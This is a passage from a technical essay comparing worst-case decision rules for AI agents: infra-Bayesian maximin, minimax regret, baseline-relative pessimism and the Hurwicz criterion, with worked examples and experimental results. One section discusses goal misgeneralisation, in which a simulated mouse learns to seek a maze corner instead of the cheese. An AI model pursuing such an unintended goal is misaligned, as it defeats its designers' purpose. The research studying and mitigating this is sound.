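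The paper then extends the square-root rate to agents that move through a series of states in each episode. The best earlier bound grew as the 2/3 power of the number of episodes. The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes but faster with the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards on the same scale, the new bound is smaller after about S⁷A episodes, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For ten states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes.

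A hypothesis that leaves some results open can also be harder to learn. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a program that predicts but doesn't act. For each case, the program names a set of possible results. It makes a mistake if the actual result is missing from the set, or if the set includes a result that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes over N cases either stops growing, grows roughly as the square root of N, or grows in proportion to N, in which case the program never really learns.

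Even a program that eventually stops making mistakes may make many first. One of Kosoy's examples has n hypotheses and n kinds of case. Under each hypothesis, the result can be 0 or 1 in every kind of case but one, where it must be 1. With n = 1,000, a program may have to make 999 mistakes before it learns which hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis predicted a single definite result, the program could learn this with at most 9 mistakes.

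The computing time is a further obstacle, because Appel and Kosoy's algorithms are not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first efficient learner for a special case, in which the possible actions and results each fill a ball and the hypotheses are linear constraints. The simpler of their two methods shows how an agent can combine optimism with pessimism:

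1. The learner keeps a guess about which average results each action could have. The guess starts out narrow.
2. It picks the action with the best worst case under that guess. If the guess allows no result at all for some action, it picks that action to find out more.
3. It repeats the action for a block of rounds and averages the results, which removes most of the noise.
4. If the average falls outside the guess, it widens the guess to include it.

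A narrow guess contains few bad results, so actions look better at first than they are, and the learner tries them. The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst within that hypothesis. It never needs to learn about bad results that the environment could produce but doesn't. Over a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and the average regret is about 1 per cent of the reward scale, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second method reduces this to about 0.1 per cent, which is the best possible rate.

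Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of their special case are NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast method that solves every instance of them. So far, a designer can count on efficient learning only for a narrow class of problems.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles only repeated choices with a few possible results and no changing state. With a single distribution, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory requires. It also finds the best policy in problems where the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice.

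One test by Aryal and colleagues has two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism sets both probabilities anew each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which secures an average of at least 0.4 per round. On average, it earns at most 0.3 less per round than the better arm would, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can earn 0.5 less. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain that both probabilities sit at particular ends of their ranges, and some of these agents pull the first arm. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

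Even if the first arm keeps doing better, Appel and Kosoy's agent doesn't switch to it. They regard this as correct, because the mechanism might be making that arm look attractive in order to exploit the agent later. By their measure the agent has no regret, although it may be missing out on 0.3 every round.

In a second test, the trap bandit, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a reward more often. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe. The greedy Bayesian agents have a prior over both, and always pull the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret here means the shortfall from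 the best policy for the actual world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

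The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong, and exactly as well as one whose prior was right. With the wrong prior, a Bayesian agent that chose by Thompson sampling did little better than the other Bayesian agent, with a median regret of 595.2. These results justify the paper's title as a claim about robustness to bad priors, though the bad prior in this test was wrong by a factor of 99.

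The last two rows matter more for forgone gains. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret. If so, a median regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It learned which arm gave the higher reward and used that knowledge to avoid that arm, so it got no evidence that the arm was safe.

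The Bayesian agent's occasional disasters don't outweigh this. It loses at most 960 in a risky world, so with one risky world in a hundred, these losses add at most 9.6 to its average regret, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent gives up almost 40 in nearly every run.

The reason is that Aryal and colleagues put "safe or risky" inside the minimum, where its probability has no effect. The designer could add a separate hypothesis that the world is safe. The regret figures imply that the trapped arm has about a 1 per cent chance of disaster per pull in a risky world, which gives it an expected reward of −9.3, against 0.3 for the other arm. An agent that already knows which arm pays better and considers only the next pull will choose the trapped arm if it gives the "safe" hypothesis a weight above 0.96. But at that weight it would also pull the trapped arm in a risky world, as the misinformed Bayesian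 agent did.

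## Measuring the worst case by regret or against a baseline

The infra-Bayesian agent missed reward in the trap bandit, and its decision rule did not count this as a loss. Under maximin, the agent compares actions by the least reward each might give, without counting how much more another action would have given. A designer can keep the worst case but have the agent measure either how far it falls short of the best available action or how much it improves on a policy that people already use.

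### Minimising the largest regret

Minimax regret, which Savage suggested in 1951 in place of maximin, picks the action whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best payoff available in the same world, is smallest:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a\in A}\ \max_{w\in W}\Big(\max_{a'\in A}u(a',w)-u(a,w)\Big)$$

The running example has these regrets:

| Action | Good | Mixed | Bad | Doom | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
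| Wait | 90 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Trial | 70 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 70 |
| Build | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent builds because a forgone gain now counts as a loss, and the 90 it would miss in Good by waiting outweighs the 10 it could lose in Bad by building. Every action has the same value in Doom, so every regret there is 0 and Doom has no effect on the choice.

A designer can use a version of the floor test to predict inaction under this rule. The agent does nothing if every other action has a regret in some world that exceeds the null action's largest regret. In the running example, this would require Trial and Build to both have payoffs below −80 in Bad.

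The trap bandit meets this condition. Avoiding the trapped arm for a whole run forgoes about 40 in a safe world, while always pulling it loses about 960 in a risky one. If these are its only two policies, an agent that minimises its largest regret therefore avoids the trapped arm, even if 99 worlds in 100 are safe.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, as maximin does, so it can be too bold. The agent in the running example would still build if Bad had a probability of 0.95, although Build's expected payoff would then be only 4.3, against 10 for Wait. It would also buy almost any lottery ticket. If winning and losing are separate worlds, the most it could lose by buying is the ticket's price, which is less than the prize it could miss by refusing.

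### An option nobody takes

The agent's choice can depend on an option that it rejects. Suppose someone offers it a bet against the project, and the bet pays 95 in Bad and 0 in Good and Mixed. If the agent takes the bet, it can't take any of the other actions.

| Action | Good | Mixed | Bad | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 50 | 85 | 90 |
| Trial | 70 | 40 | 87 | 87 |
| Build | 0 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
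| Bet | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

The agent now chooses Trial. It doesn't take the bet, but the bet raises the best payoff in Bad from 10 to 95 and so adds 85 to the regret of every other action there. If the bet paid 99, the largest regrets would be 90 for Wait, 91 for Trial, 99 for Build and 100 for Bet, and the agent would wait. Adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can therefore bring back the inaction that the designer adopted minimax regret to avoid.

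This violates a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If an agent prefers Build to Trial, offering it another option it doesn't want shouldn't reverse that preference. Maximin satisfies the principle because an action's floor depends only on its own payoffs.

The tennis match shows the same problem. If the bookmaker offers only a bet on Anabel at a billion to one, the agent accepts, since its regret is at most 1 if it bets and could be a billion if it refuses. If the agent can bet on either player, it refuses both bets. Betting on the wrong player would lose the stake and miss the billion, for a regret of a billion and one, while refusing has a regret of a billion whoever wins. An agent that may toss a coin can avoid this problem, because choosing the player by coin toss halves the largest expected regret.

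In the running example, adding the bet doesn't change the payoff of Build or Trial in any world, so a designer who cares about payoffs has no reason to switch from one to the other. The reversal is defensible if the aim is to limit forgone gains, because building in Bad misses a larger gain when the bet is available.

A designer could instead calculate regret only against a list of actions chosen in advance. If the list is Wait, Trial and Build, the bet can't change the regret of those actions, and the agent builds. The designer then has to justify the list, because missing a gain from an action outside it no longer adds to the agent's regret.

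An agent that can randomise would build about 51 per cent of the time and take the bet otherwise, with a largest expected regret of about 49. The bet can't then be called irrelevant, because the agent sometimes takes it. But at the stated probabilities this mixture has an expected payoff of only about 44, compared with 81 for Build.

The most practical reply is to limit the probability the agent can give to Bad. Suppose it knows this probability is between 0.05 and 0.50, with Good and Mixed still in the ratio 60 to 35. Its largest expected regrets are then 47.5 for Build, about 73 for Trial, 80 for Wait and 81 for Bet, so it builds whether or not the bet is on offer. Offering the bet changes the choice only if the upper limit is above about 0.85, in which case the agent takes the bet. The limit removes the reversal here, though this doesn't prove that the problem never arises with a credal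 set.

### Rewriting regret as maximin

Kosoy has remarked that minimax regret can reduce to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function. To show this with the running example, we add in each world the amount that brings the best payoff up to 100, which is 0 in Good, 40 in Mixed and 90 in Bad.

| Action | Good | Mixed | Bad | New floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
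| Trial | 30 | 60 | 98 | 30 |
| Build | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Each new floor is 100 minus the action's largest regret, so maximin on this table picks the same action as minimax regret on the original one. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can already include such offsets, so the remark suggests that a designer can reuse much of maximin's mathematics to study regret.

It doesn't show that the two rules agree about the same worlds, since one rule selects Wait and the other selects Build in the original example. Nor does it answer the objection about added options. When the bet becomes available, the amount added in Bad falls from 90 to 5, although only the agent's options have changed. A hypothesis that includes this amount therefore describes the agent's options as well as the world. The new floor also isn't a guaranteed payoff, since Build has a floor of 90 in the new table but still yields 0 in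 Bad.

### Training against a worst-case adversary

The difference between the two rules matters in training artificial agents. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted a program to design useful training levels automatically. In their main experiments, a learner that sees only its immediate surroundings must find a goal in a grid. Another program, the adversary, places the learner, the goal and then the obstacles.

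An adversary that aims to minimise the learner's payoff tends to build mazes with the goal walled off, and it has no incentive to stop. Such a maze is another form of Doom, because the learner earns nothing whatever it does and learns nothing from trying.

Dennis and colleagues gave the adversary an incentive to avoid unsolvable mazes in a method they call PAIRED:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
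2. The learner and a second learner, the antagonist, each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates the learner's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the learner's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this difference, while the learner trains to reduce it.

An unsolvable maze gives a difference of 0, so the adversary gains nothing from it. If quick solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the learner can't. As the learner improves, the mazes have to get harder.

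They then tested the learners on difficult mazes designed by a person, with 10 attempts for each of five training runs.

| Training levels | Solved Labyrinth | Solved Maze |
|---|---|---|
| From an adversary that maximises regret | 40% | 18% |
| From an adversary that minimises payoff | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

Fifty attempts per figure are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the regret-based method did best on both. In another experiment, the adversary could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The force it was allowed to use rose from 10 to 100 per cent of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the payoff-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the regret-maximising one kept the task possible.

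Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the gap between success and failure payoffs is larger than the range of payoffs within either. For example, if every success pays between 90 and 100 and every failure between 0 and 10, a policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least 80. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret of at most 10, because it can lose only the difference between two successes or between two failures. Minimax regret therefore chooses a policy of the second kind.

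### When regret stops the learning

Choosing levels by regret can also keep a learner on levels from which it has nothing more to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes T-shaped mazes where the goal is at the left or right end and the learner can't tell which. The reward is 1 for finding the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end. The learner can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average, while someone who knew where the goal was would earn 1. Its regret is therefore 1, and training can't reduce it.

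If we add ordinary mazes that the learner could learn to solve for a reward of 0.9, their regret is never above 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes. A learner that solves every ordinary maze and one that solves none both have a largest regret of 1.0, so minimax regret doesn't distinguish between them. Doom didn't cause this problem, because knowing that Doom was the actual world wouldn't have helped the agent earn more. Regret compares an agent with someone who knows which world is actual, so the largest regret may depend mainly on information that the agent can't get.

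Beukman and colleagues' remedy resembles leximin. It fixes the learner's behaviour in the situations that arise in the highest-regret levels, then minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels, and repeats this until it has covered them all. They prove that repeating the process never raises the largest regret, either across all levels or across those not yet covered. In tests with a lot of unavoidable regret, their algorithm did significantly better than standard regret-based training. They acknowledge that covering every level is infeasible in practice.

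### Regret and the wrong goal

More recent work uses regret to stop agents from learning the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In most training levels the cheese is in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to that corner rather than to the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

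Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of levels. A mouse that always finds the corner then falls short of the highest expected return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce it. But its regret in the rare levels can be close to 1, so an adversary that chooses levels with high regret will show it those levels until it learns to follow the cheese. The paper proves that if the mouse can see the whole level, a policy whose largest regret is within 0.01 of the smallest possible is also within 0.01 of the optimum for every mixture of levels.

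Maximin doesn't offer the same protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can also produce the wrong goal if some levels have a low maximum return. For example, if even one maze is unsolvable, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, including the one that always goes to the corner.

They tested this in three simple games, varying the share of levels that separated the right goal from the wrong one from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With random levels, training produced the right goal only when that share reached about 10 per cent in two games and 1 per cent in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent. The most flexible adversary succeeded in every game at every share above zero they tried, but only when the program supplied it with the value of the highest possible return in each level.

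When it used estimated regret, that adversary did worse than random level selection in a game about collecting keys to open chests. The estimate used the highest return achieved so far in a level in place of the highest possible return. High returns were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret there was too low. This kind of estimate doesn't count a gain as forgone until some agent has achieved it. The approach also requires that designers can train on the rare levels and have a correct reward in them.

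Researchers are still working on better estimates. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that regret-based training leads to increasingly complex levels and more robust agents. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a new approximation for tasks where exact regret can't be computed. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chooses levels by learnability, favouring those the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This avoids estimating the best possible return, but it doesn't by itself remove the T-maze problem, because an agent that guesses solves those mazes half the time.

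### Improving on a baseline

To calculate regret, a designer has to know the best payoff possible in every world. Comparing the agent with a baseline, such as the program a company already runs, requires only the baseline's payoff. If b is the baseline, the rule is

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \min_{w\in W}\big(u(a,w)-u(b,w)\big)$$

The baseline has a score of 0 against itself, so the agent can always secure at least that. Whatever it chooses therefore does at least as well as the baseline in every considered world. Here are the worst changes in the running example for each possible baseline, with Doom included:

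| Baseline | Wait | Trial | Build | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −2 | −10 | Wait |
| Trial | −20 | 0 | −8 | Trial |
| Build | −90 | −70 | 0 | Build |

Using Wait as the baseline removes the three-way tie that Doom caused, but the agent still waits. Wait's payoff is 10 in Good, Mixed and Bad, so the rule subtracts 10 from every payoff in those cases and keeps maximin's original ranking. Ties are still possible. If Trial's payoff in Bad were 12, its worst change would be the 0 in Doom, the same as Wait's.

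The agent keeps whichever baseline it is given, because no action here beats another in every world. A competent baseline, perhaps based on what a mentor does, gives the agent a good policy to fall back on, but if the baseline is to do nothing, the agent stays idle.

### Comparing both policies in the same world

Even if the agent keeps the baseline in the running example, this rule is more useful for finding improvements when the agent and the baseline face the same risks. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example with one certain step and one uncertain step. Both policies do the same thing at the uncertain step, but the new policy does better at the certain one.

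| Policy | If the uncertain step goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 |

A standard safety test accepts a new policy only if its worst return is at least as high as the baseline's best return. The new policy fails because its worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is 10. Even the baseline would fail this test against itself, since its worst return is −10. When both policies are compared in the same world, the new one is certain to return 1 more than the baseline, so Petrik and colleagues' rule accepts it.

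It can also combine policies, following the baseline where the model is poor and departing from it where the model is good enough to show an improvement. Sometimes the agent has to randomise. In another of their examples, one action improves on the baseline by 1 in one world and 0 in another, while a second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an average improvement of 0.5 in either world.

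Petrik and colleagues start from a model estimated from data and a limit on its error for each action in each state. If the true world is within those limits, the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline. How far it can fall short of the optimum is also bounded by the model's errors, but only in the states that the optimal policy and the baseline usually visit. For an agent that simply trusts the model, the bound depends on the model's largest error anywhere, and the agent may do worse than the baseline.

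The limits can remain wide for a long time. With ten states, ten actions and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives an error limit of about 0.54, on a scale up to 2, after 100 observations of each action in each state. Reducing this to 0.054 takes 10,000 observations of each. Until then, the agent may find few changes that it can prove are improvements.

Finding the best policy under this rule is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues also tried an approximation that treats the baseline's results as exactly known, which makes the calculation feasible. This assumption can be reasonable because a company often has plenty of data about the policy it already uses. They tested the approximation on a simple grid and a simulated battery that buys and sells electricity. With few observations on the grid, it improved on the baseline much more than the other methods did, while trusting the model could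 give much worse results than the baseline. In the battery test it did best in most cases, although the averages came from only five runs.

### Learning from records of the baseline

An agent that learns only from past records can't try an action to find out more about it. Pessimistic methods for this setting usually value each action at the low end of what the data allow. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates what this guarantees with a gambling machine that has several arms. The agent picks the arm with the highest lower estimate. If all the estimates hold, that arm is worse than the best arm by at most the amount the agent underestimated the best arm. The agent therefore gives up little if the data cover the best arm well. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent avoids actions with sparse data, even if their true value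 might be high.

Suppose one arm has a known average reward of 0.5 and the other's average is between 0.4 and 1. An agent that uses the lower estimates picks the known arm and may forgo up to 0.5. An agent that uses minimax regret picks the uncertain arm, because that arm's average is at most 0.1 below the known arm's. An agent that maximises its worst-case improvement over a baseline keeps whichever arm the baseline used.

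Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) turn the baseline comparison into a learning method in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The baseline is the behaviour policy, which produced the records. The learner proposes a policy, and a second program, the critic, looks for an estimate of long-run value that makes the proposal look as bad as possible compared with the behaviour policy. Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism. The critic incurs a penalty for contradicting the data, and lowering β, the number that sets the size of that penalty, makes the learner more pessimistic.

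They prove that with unlimited data the learner does at least as well as the behaviour policy for every β ≥ 0. The critic could always choose the true value function, which incurs no penalty, so the comparison it chooses never overstates the proposal's real improvement. Copying the behaviour policy gives a comparison of 0, so the proposal the learner picks, which has the best comparison, must score at least 0, and its real improvement can't be negative. The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true value function and that the learner can represent the behaviour policy.

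At β = 0, the critic ignores the recorded rewards and the learner imitates the behaviour policy. Absolute pessimism gives each policy a low value without comparing it with a baseline. If its critic can ignore the data, the critic can value every policy at zero, which produces the same tie as Doom, with no fallback to imitation. Cheng and colleagues' guarantee has an error term when the number of records is finite. This error shrinks as the data grow, provided that β grows more slowly than the number of records.

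They compared the two kinds of pessimism on standard tests with simulated robots. These are some of the median scores over ten runs, where higher is better:

| Records | Behaviour policy | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

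Relative pessimism beat the behaviour policy on all twelve sets of records for walking, running and hopping robots, while absolute pessimism fell below it on three. But relative pessimism fell far below the behaviour policy on all eight sets from human demonstrations or partly from copies of them. Plain imitation also did badly on these, which suggests that the learner couldn't even reproduce the behaviour policy. Cheng and colleagues also chose β for each set by testing the results in the simulator, which a designer who has only records can't do.

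Researchers are still developing the theory of absolute pessimism too. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) studies pessimistic critics for policies defined by adjustable parameters, and separates losses from poor value estimates from losses due to poor policy updates.

Relative pessimism can't make up for missing data when the baseline never acted. If the previous program always chose Wait, its records contain no results for Trial or Build. The critic can then assign both a lower value than Wait and still fit all the data, unless its possible value functions rule this out. If it does, the learner waits at every value of β.

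## Mixing the worst case with the best case or the average

If an agent has only the records of a program that never acted, comparing itself with that program gives it no reason to try anything. A designer can give it a reason by making its rule count possible gains as well as the worst case. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each action by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs. A year later, two statisticians proposed rejecting any action whose worst case is too bad and choosing the one with the highest average payoff from the rest.

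### The Hurwicz rule

Hurwicz meant his rule for situations where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains. Let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the worst payoff. The agent picks the action with the highest score:

$$H(a)=\alpha\,\min_{w\in W}u(a,w)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\,\max_{w\in W}u(a,w)$$

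At α = 1 the rule is maximin, and at α = 0 the agent looks only at the best case. The table shows the scores in the running example, then the scores after adding either Doom or a world called Windfall, which yields 100 whatever the agent does.

| Action | Good, Mixed, Bad | With Doom | With Windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10(1 − α) | 100 − 90α |
| Trial | 30 − 22α | 30(1 − α) | 100 − 92α |
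| Build | 100 − 100α | 100(1 − α) | 100 − 100α |

Without the extra worlds, the agent builds if α is below about 0.897, chooses Trial if α is between that and about 0.909, and waits if α is higher. The agent has more reason to explore when more rounds remain, so over 100 rounds it stays idle only if α is above about 0.9998.

With Doom added, every action's worst payoff is 0 and only the best payoffs differ, so the agent builds at every α below 1. With Windfall added, every action's best payoff is 100, so the agent waits at every α above 0. Adding either one can override the designer's choice of α, even though the agent's action makes no difference in Doom or in Windfall. With both added, all three actions tie.

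The rule is less fragile when the agent uses probabilities. Luce and Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook on games and decisions, describe Hurwicz's suggestion that an agent with partial knowledge use the lowest and highest expected payoffs over the distributions it can't rule out. Suppose the probability of Bad is between 0.05 and 0.95, and the probabilities of Good and Mixed are in the ratio 60 to 35. The agent then builds if α is below about 0.92 and waits if α is above about 0.93. If Doom might also have any probability up to one half, these limits rise only to about 0.96 and 0.97.

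### What happens between the extremes

The rule ignores every payoff between the best and the worst, which can make an agent almost as idle as maximin does. The earlier agent, for example, has 100 free trials of a new option and a status quo that succeeds half the time. Switching only if all 100 trials succeed barely lowers its floor. But if the new option always succeeds, an agent with this policy always switches and gets the highest possible payoff, 1.

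A policy that also switches after 99 successes does worse in the worst case and no better in the best case, so for practically every α between 0 and 1, the Hurwicz agent switches only after a perfect record. If the new option succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the agent adopts it in about 0.6 per cent of runs.

Hurwicz proved that any rule meeting four conditions must ignore the middle in this way. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, published a tidier version. (The paper dates from 1977 and went online in 2011.) The conditions, in the simplified form that *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives, are:

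1. The agent's preferences are transitive.
2. If one action is at least as good as another in every world, the agent likes it at least as much, and if it is better in every world, the agent prefers it.
3. Swapping the payoffs of two worlds makes no difference.
4. Merging two worlds makes no difference if neither action has different payoffs in them.

Build's payoffs of 0, 60 and 100 illustrate the proof. Suppose one action has payoffs of 0, 0 and 100, and another has 100, 100 and 0. Merging the first two worlds leaves 0, 100 and 100, 0, which are equally good because swapping the worlds makes no difference. So 0, 0, 100 is as good as 100, 100, 0, which is as good as 0, 100, 100 because only the order differs. Build is at least as good as 0, 0, 100 and no better than 0, 100, 100, so it is exactly as good as both, and its middle payoff of 60 doesn't affect its ranking.

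Luce and Raiffa give an example where many people find the rule's result hard to accept. One action yields 0 in the first of 100 worlds and 1 in the other 99, while a second action yields 1 in the first world and 0 in the others. The rule treats them as equally good at every α. Hurwicz could reply that anyone who prefers the first action is assuming that the 99 worlds together are more likely than the one, and a completely ignorant agent has no grounds for that. This reply is sound, but few designers are completely ignorant of how likely the worlds are.

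The rule can also rank two actions equally when one is plainly better. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) notes that the rule conflicts with the principle that an agent should prefer an action that is never worse and sometimes better, and that Johan Gustafsson uses this conflict to argue against the merging condition. Luce and Raiffa suggest deleting the inferior actions first. That breaks the tie, but it doesn't help with an action that pays 0 in Bad, 0 in Mixed and 100.1 in Good. The agent prefers this action to Build at every α below 1, giving up 60 in Mixed to gain 0.1 in Good.

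A designer could weight each payoff by its rank, for example 0.6 for the worst, 0.3 for the middle and 0.1 for the best. Build then scores 28, Trial 13.8 and Wait 10. But splitting a world in two changes the ranks, which was also a problem with leximin.

### Coin tosses and calculations in stages

Hurwicz's rule can penalise hedging, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's agents welcome. In another of Luce and Raiffa's examples, one action has payoffs of 0, 1 and 0 in three worlds, and a second has payoffs of 1, 0 and 0. With α = 1/4, each scores 3/4. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has expected payoffs of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and scores only 3/8, even though the agent will end up taking one of its two favourite actions. If a designer requires a coin toss between two optimal actions to be optimal too, α must be 1. Hurwicz could answer that an optimist enjoys anticipating a possible win and that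 the coin toss reduces this pleasure, which may be true of some people but doesn't justify building a program that way.

The score also depends on whether a program calculates it all at once or in stages. With α = 0.9, the scores calculated all at once are 10 for Wait, 10.2 for Trial and 10 for Build, so the agent chooses Trial. If the program instead combines Mixed and Bad into a score for "not Good" and then combines that with Good, Build gets 0.1 × 60 = 6 at the first stage and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 100 = 15.4 at the second. Trial gets about 11.3, so the agent chooses Build. Maximin gives each option the same score either way.

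This matters for any agent that plans several steps ahead, because planning programs usually work backwards in stages. Dynamic consistency is the demand that later choices match the original plan. *Deciding under Ignorance*, a book chapter on extending Hurwicz's rule to decision trees, says that even this demand becomes counterintuitive when the uncertainty comes from a sheer lack of information.

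### Rewriting the mixture as maximin

Kosoy has shown that a Hurwicz agent always chooses as some maximin agent would. Her argument starts from a credal set C and the weight α on the worst expected payoff, and has three steps:

1. Find the action a* with the highest Hurwicz score.
2. Find the distribution p* in C under which a* has its highest expected payoff.
3. Mix p* into every member of C, which gives the new set

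$$C_\alpha=\{\alpha\,p+(1-\alpha)\,p^{*}:\;p\in C\}$$

Under the new set, an action's worst-case expected payoff is α times its old worst-case expected payoff plus (1 − α) times its expected payoff under p*. This is at most its Hurwicz score, because its expected payoff under p* can't exceed its best expected payoff. The two are equal for a*. So a* has the highest worst-case expected payoff under the new set, and any action that ties with it is also optimal under the Hurwicz rule.

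In the running example, let C contain every distribution over Good, Mixed and Bad, and let α be 0.8. Build has the highest Hurwicz score, 20, and does best if Good is certain. The new set therefore contains every distribution that gives Good a probability of at least 0.2. Over this set, the floors are 10 for Wait, 12.4 for Trial and 20 for Build, so the maximin agent also chooses Build.

However, the new set depends on the payoffs. Suppose someone again offers the agent a bet that pays 95 in Bad and nothing in Good or Mixed. The bet's Hurwicz score is 19, so the agent still builds, and the set still gives Good a probability of at least 0.2. If the bet pays 105, its score is 21 and the agent takes it. The set that reproduces this choice gives Bad a probability of at least 0.2 and allows Good a probability of zero, even though nothing has made Bad more likely. A designer also has to find the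 Hurwicz choice before constructing the set, so using the set doesn't save any calculation.

Kosoy examines how much the rewriting complicates the agent's prior. She considers simplicity priors, which give more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. If the original prior is a simplicity prior, the new one is too, so in her view the rewriting adds little complexity. If the utility function also has a short description and α is not too small, the two rules are essentially equivalent. A small α gives a narrower prior, and at α = 0 the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with a single distribution. A utility function with a long description makes the new prior rather biased, because p* depends on that function.

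One commenter replied that the argument shows less that maximin is fundamental than that simplicity priors resemble Hurwicz-like rules. Kosoy answered that she was only showing that someone who accepts Hurwicz's rule can reduce it to maximin, not justifying the rule itself. The reason she gave for accepting the rule is that nobody can then accuse the agent of being biased towards pessimism.

### Which mixtures an agent can learn

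In another note, Kosoy asks which decision rules could replace maximin in an infra-Bayesian agent, whose hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified. (In this note she gives the best case weight t, so α is 1 − t, but in the note on rewriting α is t.) Her test is again learnability, but she measures it by each rule's own score, which must approach the best possible under the true hypothesis as the agent's horizon grows.

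Maximin is learnable for hypotheses with finitely many states if the agent can always get from any state to any other. Kosoy states that the Hurwicz rule is also learnable, for any weight. The requirement that the agent can move between any two states excludes traps, but weaker conditions are also enough, such as always being able to return to the starting state.

Many other combinations fail, including some that a designer might well want. Kosoy says that adding the worst case for one reward to the worst case for a different reward is not learnable in general. To see why, suppose a company cares about profit and goodwill, and scores each action by its lowest expected profit plus its lowest expected goodwill. Action B always yields 0.4 of each. Action A yields one unit of either profit or goodwill.

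| Hypothesis | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A always yields profit | 1 | 0.8 |
| A always yields goodwill | 1 | 0.8 |
| A yields either, with nothing known about which | 0 | 0.8 |

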